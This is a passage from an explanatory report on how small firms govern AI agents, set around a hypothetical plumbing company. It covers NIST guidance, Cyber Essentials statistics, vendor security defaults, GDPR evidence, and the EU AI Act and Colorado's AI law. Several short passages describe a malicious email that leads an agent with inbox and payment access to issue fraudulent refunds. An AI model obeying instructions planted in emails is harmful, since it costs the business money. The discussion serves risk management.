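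Eight people at one company can't represent small firms in general, and these eight build AI for a living. An outside facilitator helped run the workshop, but the participants were answering a colleague whose job is governance. If anything, that would have made them kinder about formal risk management, so their low opinion of it is probably sincere.

If the owner of a plumbing company checked its AI agent informally, one feature at a time, he or she could miss a danger. Letting the agent read the inbox would look harmless, and so would letting it pay small refunds. A written list of the agent's connections would reveal the danger of combining the two, but the owner would see that benefit only after making the list. The office manager, however, would keep a refund log without persuasion because she needs it for the accounts.

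People check AI carefully when they can see how a mistake would hurt them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, held between July and October 2023. Making an AI draft fit to send to a client was usually harder than getting the draft. Workers checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and refused to give the AI some tasks at all. The person using the tool often also had to answer to the client, which gave them enough reason to be careful.

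A survey about frameworks would miss this kind of oversight. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes responsible AI in such firms as typically pragmatic, with few formal oversight bodies. An owner who has never heard of NIST may therefore supervise a chatbot quite well. The interviews rely on workers' self-reports, and Abdulhamid and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, don't treat the two countries as representative. But the habit they describe is familiar, since most people treat a letter drafted for them by someone else in the same way.

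The habit of checking a chatbot's draft before using it doesn't carry over to an agent, which can act without waiting for a person. A small firm that managed a chatbot safely by common sense could therefore lose most of its oversight by switching to an agent. Somebody then has to decide which actions should wait for approval. A framework calls for that decision, so it may be more useful to a small firm for an agent than it was for a chatbot.

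### Cost, time and AI that arrives unasked

Between September and November 2024, the US Federal Reserve's Small Business Credit Survey asked firms with fewer than 500 employees whether they were using or planning to use AI and, if so, which tools and for what purpose. More than 8,500 replied in their own words. In *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026) found from these replies that nearly 40% of the firms used AI or planned to, while just over half did neither.

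Many of the firms that didn't use AI cited cost or lack of time. A small healthcare practice wanted software that complied with privacy law but could find it only at prices meant for large organisations. Others had nobody free to learn a new system or train the staff. Some, including a business that makes cheeseburgers, saw no use for AI in their work.

These are reasons for not using AI, and none is directly about frameworks. The survey didn't ask what was holding firms back, so the reasons come from people who volunteered them, and Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues don't count how many gave each one. The sample also isn't random, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026).

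The comments still make lack of time a plausible explanation. An owner who can't find an afternoon to try software that might bring in work is unlikely to spend one on a framework that won't. Firms with agents differ because they found the time or paid someone else to do the work. But some of them presumably bought an agent because the owner was too busy to answer the phone, and an owner that busy would have little time to supervise it.

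Other comments came from firms that had never really chosen to use AI. Some used it only where it came with software they already needed. One complained that its bookkeeping program had added AI that users couldn't turn off. NIST's Map function is meant to end in a decision on whether to use a system at all, but an owner who gets AI through a software update may never face that decision.

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NIST AI RMF and similar frameworks assume that an organisation owns the AI it uses, and don't directly address the personal accounts that employees use for work. This is a little harsh on NIST, because its framework includes keeping an inventory of AI systems and covers components from other companies, although an inventory only helps with tools that somebody knows about.

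### Ignorance

Very small firms seem to know less about AI governance. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators, found in *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026) that micro firms were more likely to be unfamiliar with governance when developing or buying AI. The smallest firms also lagged in keeping track of problems and in telling customers how they used data. The paper draws on a survey of British firms and on interviews with senior people in government, regulators, AI suppliers and businesses.

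In *Bridging the AI competence gap*, Kosonen found that small and medium-sized Finnish companies in technology and the creative industries were keen to learn about AI but also struggled to evaluate its risks and find practical training. A plumbing company would probably have the same difficulty, since even technology companies do.

A firm that knows what to ask may still not get an answer. The DRCF found that small and medium-sized firms mostly buy generative AI, often get little long-term support, and are less likely to insist on information about a system's limits when they buy it. Experienced negotiators said that the few large providers change their contract terms only for very large deals. An owner paying $29 a month could ask how the agent handles malicious emails and get only a link to a help page. The small firms nevertheless reported that their purchases had met expectations, so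 many may see no reason to ask.

Ignorance alone can't explain why firms don't act on a framework. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, nearly half of the AI-using businesses that understood official guidance still had no AI policy. The start-up's developers had a governance officer to explain the requirements and still put formal risk management in the Money Pit. The simulated staff at the lender had the framework and understood their roles, but they rarely got as far as reducing risk.

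More explanation of the same kind would therefore probably achieve little. People the DRCF interviewed wanted examples and templates that show how rules apply to everyday work. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST link each task to the decision it improves, the warning sign it produces, the person who interprets that sign, the authority needed to act, and the available fixes.

The plumbing company could fit an entry of that kind on a card beside the office manager's screen. If the agent pays more than three refunds in a day, she gets a text message, and she can disconnect the agent from the payment account without calling the IT firm. Setting this up might take the IT firm an hour. Neither the DRCF nor Simons and Broniatowski tested whether guidance in this form would change what a firm does, but the owner could at least see what the guidance was for.

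## What cybersecurity guidance achieved among small firms

Short, practical guidance has already been tried for years in cybersecurity. In 2014 the British government launched Cyber Essentials, a scheme with five technical controls against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can log in to what, and protection against malware. A firm can adopt the controls without certification, or it can pay for a certificate that lasts a year. For the basic certificate, the firm answers questions about its systems and an assessor checks the answers. For the Plus version, an auditor also tests its computers.

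With only five controls, Cyber Essentials is much closer to a card an office manager could keep beside the screen than to NIST's 72 outcomes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) owns the scheme, and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that it stops at five because each addition would make certification harder and more expensive. If most small firms have not adopted Cyber Essentials either, shortening the AI frameworks won't be enough to reach them.

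### Who knows of the scheme and who has a certificate

The best evidence is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the latest in a series that goes back ten years. A random sample of 2,112 British businesses, excluding sole traders, responded between August and December 2025. The table gives the results by number of employees, along with certificate figures from CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). CyberSmart, which sells certification, calculated these by dividing the official count of certificates for the year to June 2026 by the number of businesses of each size. Two-factor authentication (2FA) means asking for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone.

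| | Under 10 | 10 to 49 | 50 to 249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Hold a certificate | 1.4% | 7.4% | 24% | 52% |
| Assessed their cyber risks in the past year | about 27% | 41% | 62% | 72% |
| Require 2FA somewhere | 43% | about 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

The two figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the result for all businesses and the number of firms of each size. The true shares of firms with a certificate are probably a little lower than the table suggests, because one organisation can hold several certificates.

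Most very small firms have never heard of Cyber Essentials, but lack of awareness only partly explains why so few are certified. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, about nine in ten of those that know of the scheme don't have a certificate. In the plumbing company's size class, the figure is about seven in ten.

Certificate counts can also be used to check what firms say about themselves. In DSIT's survey, 12% of firms with 10 to 49 employees said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 5% a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, certificates rose from 5.7% to 6.7% of firms that size, so most of the jump in the survey can't have come from firms getting certified. Some firms may follow the controls without a certificate, some may be mistaken, and chance alone can move the result by a few points in a sample of 507 small firms. A researcher with only the survey would have concluded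 that take-up had more than doubled.

The awareness figures may also be too high. In the same survey, 21% of firms with fewer than ten employees said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice, compared with 14% for Cyber Essentials. The code is for companies that develop or sell software, and the government had launched it only three months before the interviews began. Cyber Essentials had been running for eleven years, so it is unlikely that more hairdressers and builders knew of the code. Some respondents probably said yes because the name sounded like something they ought to know.

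### The 3% figure, and why so few firms certify

An often-repeated figure is that only 3% of small British firms held a certificate in 2025. CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* takes it from *The Confidence Code*, a report on AI that the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) published in July 2026. FSB's AI research drew on 904 small business owners in November 2025, according to National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*. But FSB may have taken the number from DSIT's previous survey, which also found 3%, for businesses of all sizes. The figure is about right either way, since the certificates issued in the year to June 2025 come to about 2% of employers with fewer than 50 staff.

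FSB gives cost and time as reasons why few firms certify and some let their certificates lapse. The government is now testing whether a lower price helps. In November 2026, DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount for firms with fewer than 250 employees, which brings the price down to between £80 and £125 plus tax. The full price must therefore have been about £320 to £500 before tax.

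The fee is probably a smaller expense than the upgrades and staff time. A small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that it couldn't just find "18 grand" for new computer systems. A large manufacturer said its machines ran on old software that would never comply. Someone also has to answer the questions, change the settings and do it again next year. If the number of certificates among the smallest firms barely rises in 2027 despite the discount, the upgrades and staff time are likely to be the reason.

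Some smaller businesses in DSIT's interviews felt that the guidance was meant for larger companies with systems they didn't have, and one owner wanted "a really simple" guide to what to think about. NCSC had already written one, the Small Business Guide, but only 13% of firms with fewer than ten employees, and 17% of those with 10 to 49, had heard of it. NCSC has acknowledged that government guidance for small organisations doesn't reach enough of them, is hard for them to find, and doesn't enable them to act.

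### Five years of little progress

Cyber Essentials certification is growing, but from a very low base. In February 2024, ten years after the scheme's launch, more than five million organisations were eligible but the total was just over 31,000 certificates, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. By June 2026 the total had passed 46,000. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of the latest year's certificates were renewals. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, the share with a certificate rose by about a quarter of a percentage point in a year, and at that pace it would take more than 30 years to reach 10%.

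A low certificate count would matter less if firms were adopting the controls anyway, but the share of businesses reporting controls in all five areas fell from 29% to 24% in five years. That 24% is still more than the share that had heard of Cyber Essentials. The next table combines the latest survey with earlier results from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

| Share of businesses with the control | 2021 | 2023 | Late 2025 |
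|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on strong passwords | 79% | 70% | 74% |
| Firewalls | 78% | 66% | 74% |
| Restricted administrator rights | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 43% | 31% | 34% |

All four controls became less common between 2021 and 2023, mainly among the smallest firms, and none has fully recovered. The government promoted Cyber Essentials throughout. Surveys can't rule out that use of the controls would have fallen further without that effort, but five years of guidance didn't produce the steady improvement it was meant to.

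Larger firms made more progress. Between the *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* and the latest survey, the share that had assessed their cyber risks rose from 51% to 62% among medium-sized businesses and from 63% to 72% among large ones, but only from 29% to 30% among businesses overall. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, it went from 41% to 48% and back to 41% in three successive surveys, so a one-year rise is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

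DSIT also asked businesses what they had done after seeing official guidance. Of those that recalled any, 38% had made at least one change and 46% had done nothing. Since 58% of all businesses recalled some guidance, about 22% of all businesses say they changed something because of it. That is a respectable result for free advice, although it relies on people's memories of why they made changes. Many of these businesses hired an outside security provider, which was the most common single change.

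The form of the advice may affect whether firms act on it. NCSC now offers a Cyber Action Toolkit, which gives a small firm a few tailored tasks at a time and tracks its progress. CyberSmart reports that NCSC's research with 2,500 users found the toolkit more effective at prompting action than static guidance. But people who try a toolkit have already decided to spend time on security, so the research provides little evidence about how to reach everyone else.

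### NIST's guides for small firms

American small firms have had shorter versions of NIST's security frameworks since 2024. The small-business quick-start guide to the Cybersecurity Framework condenses it into a few pages of suggested actions and questions, arranged under six functions. SP 1314 introduces small organisations to NIST's older Risk Management Framework for cybersecurity. A firm that follows that framework prepares, categorises its systems by the harm a failure could do, selects controls, implements and assesses them, has a senior person accept the remaining risk, and keeps monitoring.

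SP 1314 makes those seven steps easier to understand but doesn't remove any of them. The plumbing company's owner would still have to choose suitable controls from a catalogue written for specialists, then formally accept the risk on behalf of their own business. The Cybersecurity Framework guide is a better fit because much of it consists of tasks an owner could do in a morning, such as listing the firm's hardware and software or turning on 2FA.

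No published figures appear to show how many small firms have used either guide, or whether those that did became safer. Neither guide leads to a certificate that could be counted, and no American survey matches DSIT's annual questions about named schemes. Those questions at least show British officials that their results are disappointing. If NIST produces a quick-start guide to its AI framework for small firms, it will need a way to measure use from the start to know whether the guide reached them.

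### Whether the controls work

The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. In 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited this as evidence that the scheme works. If the figure fairly measured the controls' effect, it would be a strong argument for getting a similar list of controls for AI agents to as many firms as possible.

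According to NCSC, the number comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. An earlier figure, which CyberSmart (2024) traces to NCSC's 2023 annual review, was an 80% reduction. Both figures come from comparing certified and uncertified organisations that were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Firms that choose to certify are probably also more likely to back up their files and question odd invoices.

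An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that certification had no effect, and that careful firms made one claim a year per 1,000 firms while careless ones made 15. If all certified firms and a fifth of uncertified firms were careful, the uncertified firms would average about 12 claims per 1,000. Certified firms would then be 92% less likely to claim than uncertified ones.

The controls probably had some effect, because explaining the result without them would mean assuming a fifteenfold difference between careful and careless firms. But claim counts may also mislead because some firms may not realise that free insurance came with their certificate, and so won't claim on it. In DSIT's survey, the person most responsible for cybersecurity at 22% of businesses couldn't say whether the business had any cyber insurance.

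Comparing reported breaches instead would introduce the opposite error, because it would make security controls appear to cause breaches. In the same survey, 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees, even though each control in the table was more common among large businesses. Large businesses are also more attractive targets, with more staff to receive phishing emails and more specialists to notice an attack.

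The government also commissioned an evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to CyberSmart's summary, 69% of those surveyed said they were more competitive after certifying, and 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These are the opinions of organisations that had chosen to pay for a certificate. They suggest that the scheme has some value, but a comparison with similar firms that didn't certify is still missing.

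A better reason to trust the controls is that they block known routes of attack. Muncaster reports a survey of 500 British small and medium-sized firms in which phishing, unpatched software, weak passwords and poor monitoring caused most incidents. ESET, the security company that ran the survey, sells protection against these problems, but few experts would dispute the list. Installing an update fixes the vulnerability it was written for, whether or not the owner is careful. How many incidents this prevents across small firms is still unknown. Researchers could estimate the number with a trial, for instance by offering free certification to a random half of applicants and comparing losses a year later. The new discount does not provide such a comparison because it is open to all small and medium-sized firms at once.

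### Guidance compared with defaults

A vendor can also turn a control on by default, so that a busy owner gets it without having to be persuaded or do anything.

Since October 2019, Microsoft has turned on security defaults, a package that includes 2FA, for new business customers of its cloud login service. In 2022 it said that the package covered more than 30 million organisations worldwide, that most of them left it on, and that they had 80% fewer account compromises than its customers as a whole. It then began extending the package to older customers that had never changed their security settings. By comparison, Cyber Essentials has about 46,000 certificates after twelve years.

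Microsoft's 80% has some of the same weakness as the insurers' 92%, since it also compares two groups that differ in other ways. Customers on the defaults tend to be newer and simpler organisations, while the comparison group includes large companies that attackers deliberately target. But few of these customers chose the defaults because they were careful, so the most serious objection to the insurance figure applies less here. Google's experience with personal accounts is closer to a before-and-after test. Google automatically enrolled about 150 million people in 2FA during 2021 and reported that account compromises among them fell by half.

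In DSIT's survey, the share of businesses that require 2FA rose from 40% to 47% in a year, and from 35% to 43% among those with fewer than ten employees. The share that do risk assessments, which software vendors can't switch on for their customers, stayed flat. This is consistent with vendors having caused much of the rise in 2FA, but DSIT didn't ask firms why they had adopted it.

Other controls fit the pattern reasonably well. Malware protection (81%) and firewalls (74%) come with most office computers, and businesses report them far more often than staff training (19%) or a policy on prompt updates (34%), which somebody has to organise. The exception is restricting administrator rights, which 73% of businesses report even though it usually takes a deliberate decision. Perhaps outside IT firms make that decision for many of their clients.

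Defaults haven't solved the problem either. More than half of the smallest firms still report that they don't require 2FA, years after Microsoft's change. One vendor's default protects only that vendor's product, and a customer can turn it off. Some products don't offer 2FA. A medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told DSIT's interviewers that it had bought a new customer-management system that didn't support it, even though the person responsible for security had pointed this out beforehand.

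That company knew about the control and wanted it, so more guidance would have made no difference. Most businesses give security less thought when they buy software. Only 22% said it counted to a large extent, while 38% said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. Owners who reason this way rely entirely on the security features the vendor has chosen to switch on.

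### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Small firms manage cybersecurity and AI agents with the same budgets and often the same people. In businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the person most responsible for cybersecurity was most often a general office manager (26%). The plumbing company's office manager would therefore probably be in charge of passwords as well as refunds. An outside provider handles cybersecurity for 64% of firms that size and 44% of smaller ones, and would be an obvious source of advice about an agent.

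Firms also seem to be treating AI risk much as they treated cyber risk. Among businesses that use AI or are adopting or considering it, DSIT found that 24% had any security practices for managing its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. Given what happened to risk assessments, many of the firms with plans may not carry them out.

Some security controls apply directly to AI agents. If the plumbing company gave its agent a separate login with limited rights, an attacker who took over the agent would have access to less, just as if they had taken over an employee's limited account. Requiring two-factor authentication on the owner's account would make it harder for a stranger to change the agent's instructions.

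But Cyber Essentials would not have stopped most of what could go wrong at the plumbing company. Its controls are meant to keep out intruders, and the agent is authorized to use the system. Even with every computer patched and every password strong, the agent could by mistake refund $80 that the company didn't owe or promise a free repair. The malicious email that leads to twenty refunds would probably get past these controls too, because it contains only ordinary sentences, which malware scanners aren't designed to block.

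AI agents also have no equivalent of the five controls. Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms* reports that FSB wants the government to back a "Responsible AI Essentials" certificate, and CyberSmart has sketched what it might contain. The certificate would have one standard, but the questions would depend on what a firm's AI can do. A firm would answer only a few questions about a writing assistant with no sensitive data, and more about software that can search internal records or change business systems. CyberSmart would presumably like to sell the certificate, but the principle is sound.

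Its accompanying toolkit is less suitable for agents. CyberSmart would have firms first list their AI tools and set rules for company data, then assess suppliers and train staff. Limits on what an agent may do, approval points, logs and preparations for stopping it come only at the third and most advanced level. That order suits a firm that starts with a chatbot and gradually adopts more ambitious uses, but an owner who has just switched on an answering agent needs the third-level measures immediately. DSIT's figures on follow-through suggest that many owners would never reach that level.

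A short list for agents would also be harder to write. Nearly every firm should install security updates, and an assessor can check whether it has, but the right limit on an agent depends on its job. A $200 daily cap on refunds might suit a plumbing company but be too low for a furniture shop, where a single returned sofa could exceed it. The list could still require that some cap exists, that the agent has its own login, and that a named person can switch it off. An assessor could verify all three without understanding the model.

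The success of 2FA may also make defaults look easier than they will be for agents. Entering a code takes a few seconds and doesn't stop anyone from working. Having to approve every refund removes much of the reason for having an agent, so an owner has a strong incentive to turn the approval step off, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. A cap on daily refunds doesn't interfere with the owner's work on an ordinary day, so it is more likely to still be on when the twenty fraudulent requests arrive.

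## What legal duties do to small firms, and what AI laws ask of them

No law requires small firms to follow Cyber Essentials. Binding rules are harder to ignore, and research on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) suggests that they change what firms do, although some firms respond by withdrawing products. The new AI laws are also binding, but they require very little of a plumbing company whose agent answers calls and pays refunds.

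### What happened under the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, two years after the EU passed it. It gives people rights over the data that businesses hold about them, such as the right to see it or have it deleted. Regulators can fine an offender up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law applies to firms anywhere in the world that handle EU residents' personal data.

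*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. The remaining apps intruded less on users' privacy, though this partly continued an earlier trend. The number of new apps that quickly became popular fell nearly as much as the total, so users would have wanted some of the missing apps.

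The GDPR applies so widely that the researchers had no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Other changes in the app market could explain some of the fall. But their survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 suggests that the law was one cause. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so these figures may be too low.

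Two other studies cover more kinds of business. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world by how exposed their industries were to the GDPR. Profits fell by about 8% at exposed companies. The loss was nearly twice as large at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, and use remained lower only for advertising services, the category that regulators watched most closely. A legal duty can apparently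 make firms act fast, but they may not sustain the change unless they expect somebody to check.

Firms also learned about the GDPR late. Janßen and colleagues measured interest in it through Google searches, posts on developers' forums and edits to its Wikipedia article, and all three peaked in the quarter when it took effect. Nearly a year and a half later, 36% of the German developers still said that not knowing the details was a difficulty, although many of them made their living from personal data. Administrative burdens were a difficulty for 85%.

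A business's chance of being fined under the GDPR was tiny. By April 2022, after almost four years, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, including €225 million for WhatsApp alone. The EU has more than 20 million businesses, so at most about one in 20,000 had been fined. Some owners still reacted strongly, including one developer who "removed several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk".

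A plumbing company can stop using AI more easily than an app developer can stop making apps. If the owner, worried about a law, no longer let the agent issue refunds, the office manager would have a few more refunds to issue each month, and the twenty fraudulent $95 refunds could no longer happen. A study of the law's effects might count that change as lost innovation. But if the owner also switched off the answering service, customers who call at night would lose something useful.

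### A fixed cost spread over 12 people and over 1,200

The German developers mentioned paying for legal advice and data protection officers. These costs, like the work of following a framework, don't shrink in proportion to the firm's size.

Suppose that complying with an AI law costs a company $6,000 a year, made up of $3,000 in legal advice and 60 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. Suppose also that both companies in the table earn $150,000 in revenue per employee and keep 8% of it as profit.

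| | 12 employees | 1,200 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per employee | $500 | $5 |
| Annual revenue | $1.8 million | $180 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.33% | 0.003% |
| Cost as a share of profit | 4.2% | 0.04% |

The hundredfold difference is exaggerated, because the larger company probably runs more AI systems and operates in more places. But if it spent 20 times as much, its cost would still be $100 per employee, a fifth of the plumbing company's. It would have to spend $600,000 for the two to be equal.

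Lawmakers could exempt small firms or ask less of everyone. They could also give the duty to the vendor, which can spread the cost over its customers. A vendor with 50,000 customers might spend $500,000 to make its agent tell callers they are talking to an AI, or $10 per customer. If each customer instead spent $500 learning about the rule and complying on its own, the total would be $25 million, and many would never learn about the rule at all. But a vendor can't take over every duty, because it doesn't know, for example, which refunds a particular plumbing company owes.

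### What the EU's AI Act asks of every deployer

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, roughly the companies that develop an AI system and sell it under their own name. The Act defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" other than for personal purposes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The plumbing company would be a deployer if it operated in the EU.

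One duty has applied to every deployer, whatever its size, since February 2025. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning that they understood the AI they worked with. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July. Firms now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anybody reaches a particular level. The legislators' reasons included the burden on smaller firms. An earlier draft, in a document of the Council of the European Union (2026), would have placed the duty on governments and the European Commission instead of on firms.

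An hour of training for the office manager would probably be enough for the plumbing company to comply. That hour would be useful if it covered why an agent that reads strangers' emails shouldn't also control the payment account, but a general webinar on chatbots might satisfy the law equally well. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and these could steer firms toward the more useful training if they include an agent like this one.

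Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, lists voice assistants and AI agents among the systems covered, and notes that people must be told by the first interaction at the latest. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also includes agents that interact with people, and explains that providers have to design the disclosure into the system. Jobber only encourages its users to tell callers that an AI is answering. A vendor selling a similar receptionist in the EU has to build in the disclosure, so it doesn't depend on whether the plumber who buys the system knows about the AI Act.

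This arrangement works less well when a firm builds its own agent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* quotes the definition of a provider, which includes a business that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the plumbing company's IT firm had built the answering agent in a no-code tool, and the agent introduced itself as the company's assistant, the company might well be the provider. It would then have to arrange the disclosure itself. One sentence at the start of each call would be enough, but the owner would first have to learn that building the agent had changed the company's legal role.

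A large company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small one. A twelve-person plumbing company with a turnover of €1.5 million could therefore be fined at most €45,000. That is still a frightening sum for a company of that size, although an authority would be unlikely to start with the maximum.

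Data protection law probably requires more of the company than the AI Act does. The company's AI agent handles names, addresses and call recordings. Under the GDPR, a customer could ask for a copy of those recordings or have the company delete them, and the owner would need to know where the vendor keeps them.

### High-risk uses, and what the Omnibus postponed

The AI Act's heavier duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, lists CV screening, performance monitoring, task allocation and credit scoring as high-risk uses that businesses commonly encounter. The list doesn't include answering the phone, booking a visit or refunding $80.

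Article 26 sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do. According to INNOQ's *Article 26*, the main duties are to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, inform and train staff, keep logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must tell people when high-risk AI plays a part in decisions about them.

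A firm of twelve people could meet most of these duties if the provider's instructions were clear. The duties are similar to the parts of the NIST framework that the plumbing company could carry out without help, such as deciding who oversees the system. The provider, which has access to the model, is responsible for the testing and technical documentation.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The rest of the timetable mostly held. According to the European Commission (2026), most of the Act's rules, and the powers to enforce them, began to apply in August 2026.

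Some high-risk systems may stay exempt for longer, because if a provider put a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. An owner who bought a CV-screening tool in 2026 could still be using it lawfully in 2029 without any of the Article 26 duties. This will probably be rare for products built on language models, since vendors update them so often, but a small firm can't easily tell whether an update counts as a significant change.

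The Omnibus also gives small firms some relief, nearly all of it for those that develop AI. Small developers can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and a simpler quality management system, and they get priority access to the EU-level scheme for testing new systems under supervision. Small deployers mainly get the promise of guidance and a requirement that authorities consider a small firm's interests and economic viability when setting a penalty. Deployers had fewer duties to begin with, so the difference is less unfair than it looks.

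An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't prove that a firm complies with the Act, because voluntary certification and legal conformity aren't interchangeable, as Dhiman stresses.

### Colorado's repeal and replacement

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care, assess the system's impact every year, run a risk management programme and notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the act was due to take effect. The governor signed the act's replacement on 14 May.

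Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan legislative committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) follows that committee's recommendations and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law.

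The new law regulates automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. A deployer has to do four main things:

- Tell people in advance, for example through a prominent public notice, that it uses such technology.
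- After a decision that goes against someone, explain within 30 days what the decision was and what part the technology played.
- Let that person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.
- Keep records for three years.

The law defines human review as review by someone who is trained, has the authority to overrule the system and access to the underlying evidence, and doesn't simply default to the system's output. The office manager who approves refunds without reading them wouldn't meet this definition if the law covered refunds. It almost certainly doesn't, because home repairs aren't among the seven areas, and the law expressly excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage.

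The law could help small deployers by requiring developers to describe a system's known limitations, explain how to monitor it and give notice of important updates. Even a small firm with no bargaining power would be entitled to some of the answers that a plumbing company that pays $29 a month for an AI receptionist may struggle to get. But these duties cover only products that developers market or configure for consequential decisions, so the receptionist's vendor would owe the plumbing company nothing under this law.

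The new law removes the two provisions of the 2024 act that mattered most to small firms. One excused certain deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessments. Alston & Bird points out that the new law has no such exemption. This matters less to small firms because the new law drops those two duties for everyone. The other provision gave firms that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 a defence against enforcement. The new law has no equivalent defence, and firms that comply with it must still comply with all other laws.

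Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law, and must usually give the firm 60 days to fix the violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Two days a week is little time to cover all the businesses in Colorado that use AI to hire people. From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the state brought and how many firms got time to fix a violation.

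### Where the plumbing company stands

The table applies both laws to what the company's agent does now and to three uses that the owner might add later.

| Use | EU AI Act | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering calls and booking visits | The provider must disclose the AI; the company must support staff literacy | Outside the law |
| Paying refunds | Staff literacy only | Almost certainly outside |
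| Assigning jobs according to each plumber's past performance | High-risk from December 2027 | Possibly covered, if it affects pay |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk from December 2027 | Covered |
| Deciding which customers may pay in instalments | High-risk from December 2027 if it assesses creditworthiness | Probably covered, as lending |

The owner could add one of the last three uses without noticing that different legal rules now apply. Suppose the agent already books visits and, to improve the schedule slightly, the owner tells it to send the plumbers with the fewest complaints to the most expensive jobs. The AI Act treats allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour as high-risk, and if the plumbers earn commission, Colorado's exclusion for routine scheduling might no longer apply.

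If 40 people apply for a job and the company uses AI to rank them, the 39 who don't get it could each be entitled to an explanation within 30 days. An office manager might finish these in an afternoon by adapting one letter. The company would also have to offer a human review to anyone who asked, and ten reviews could take much longer.

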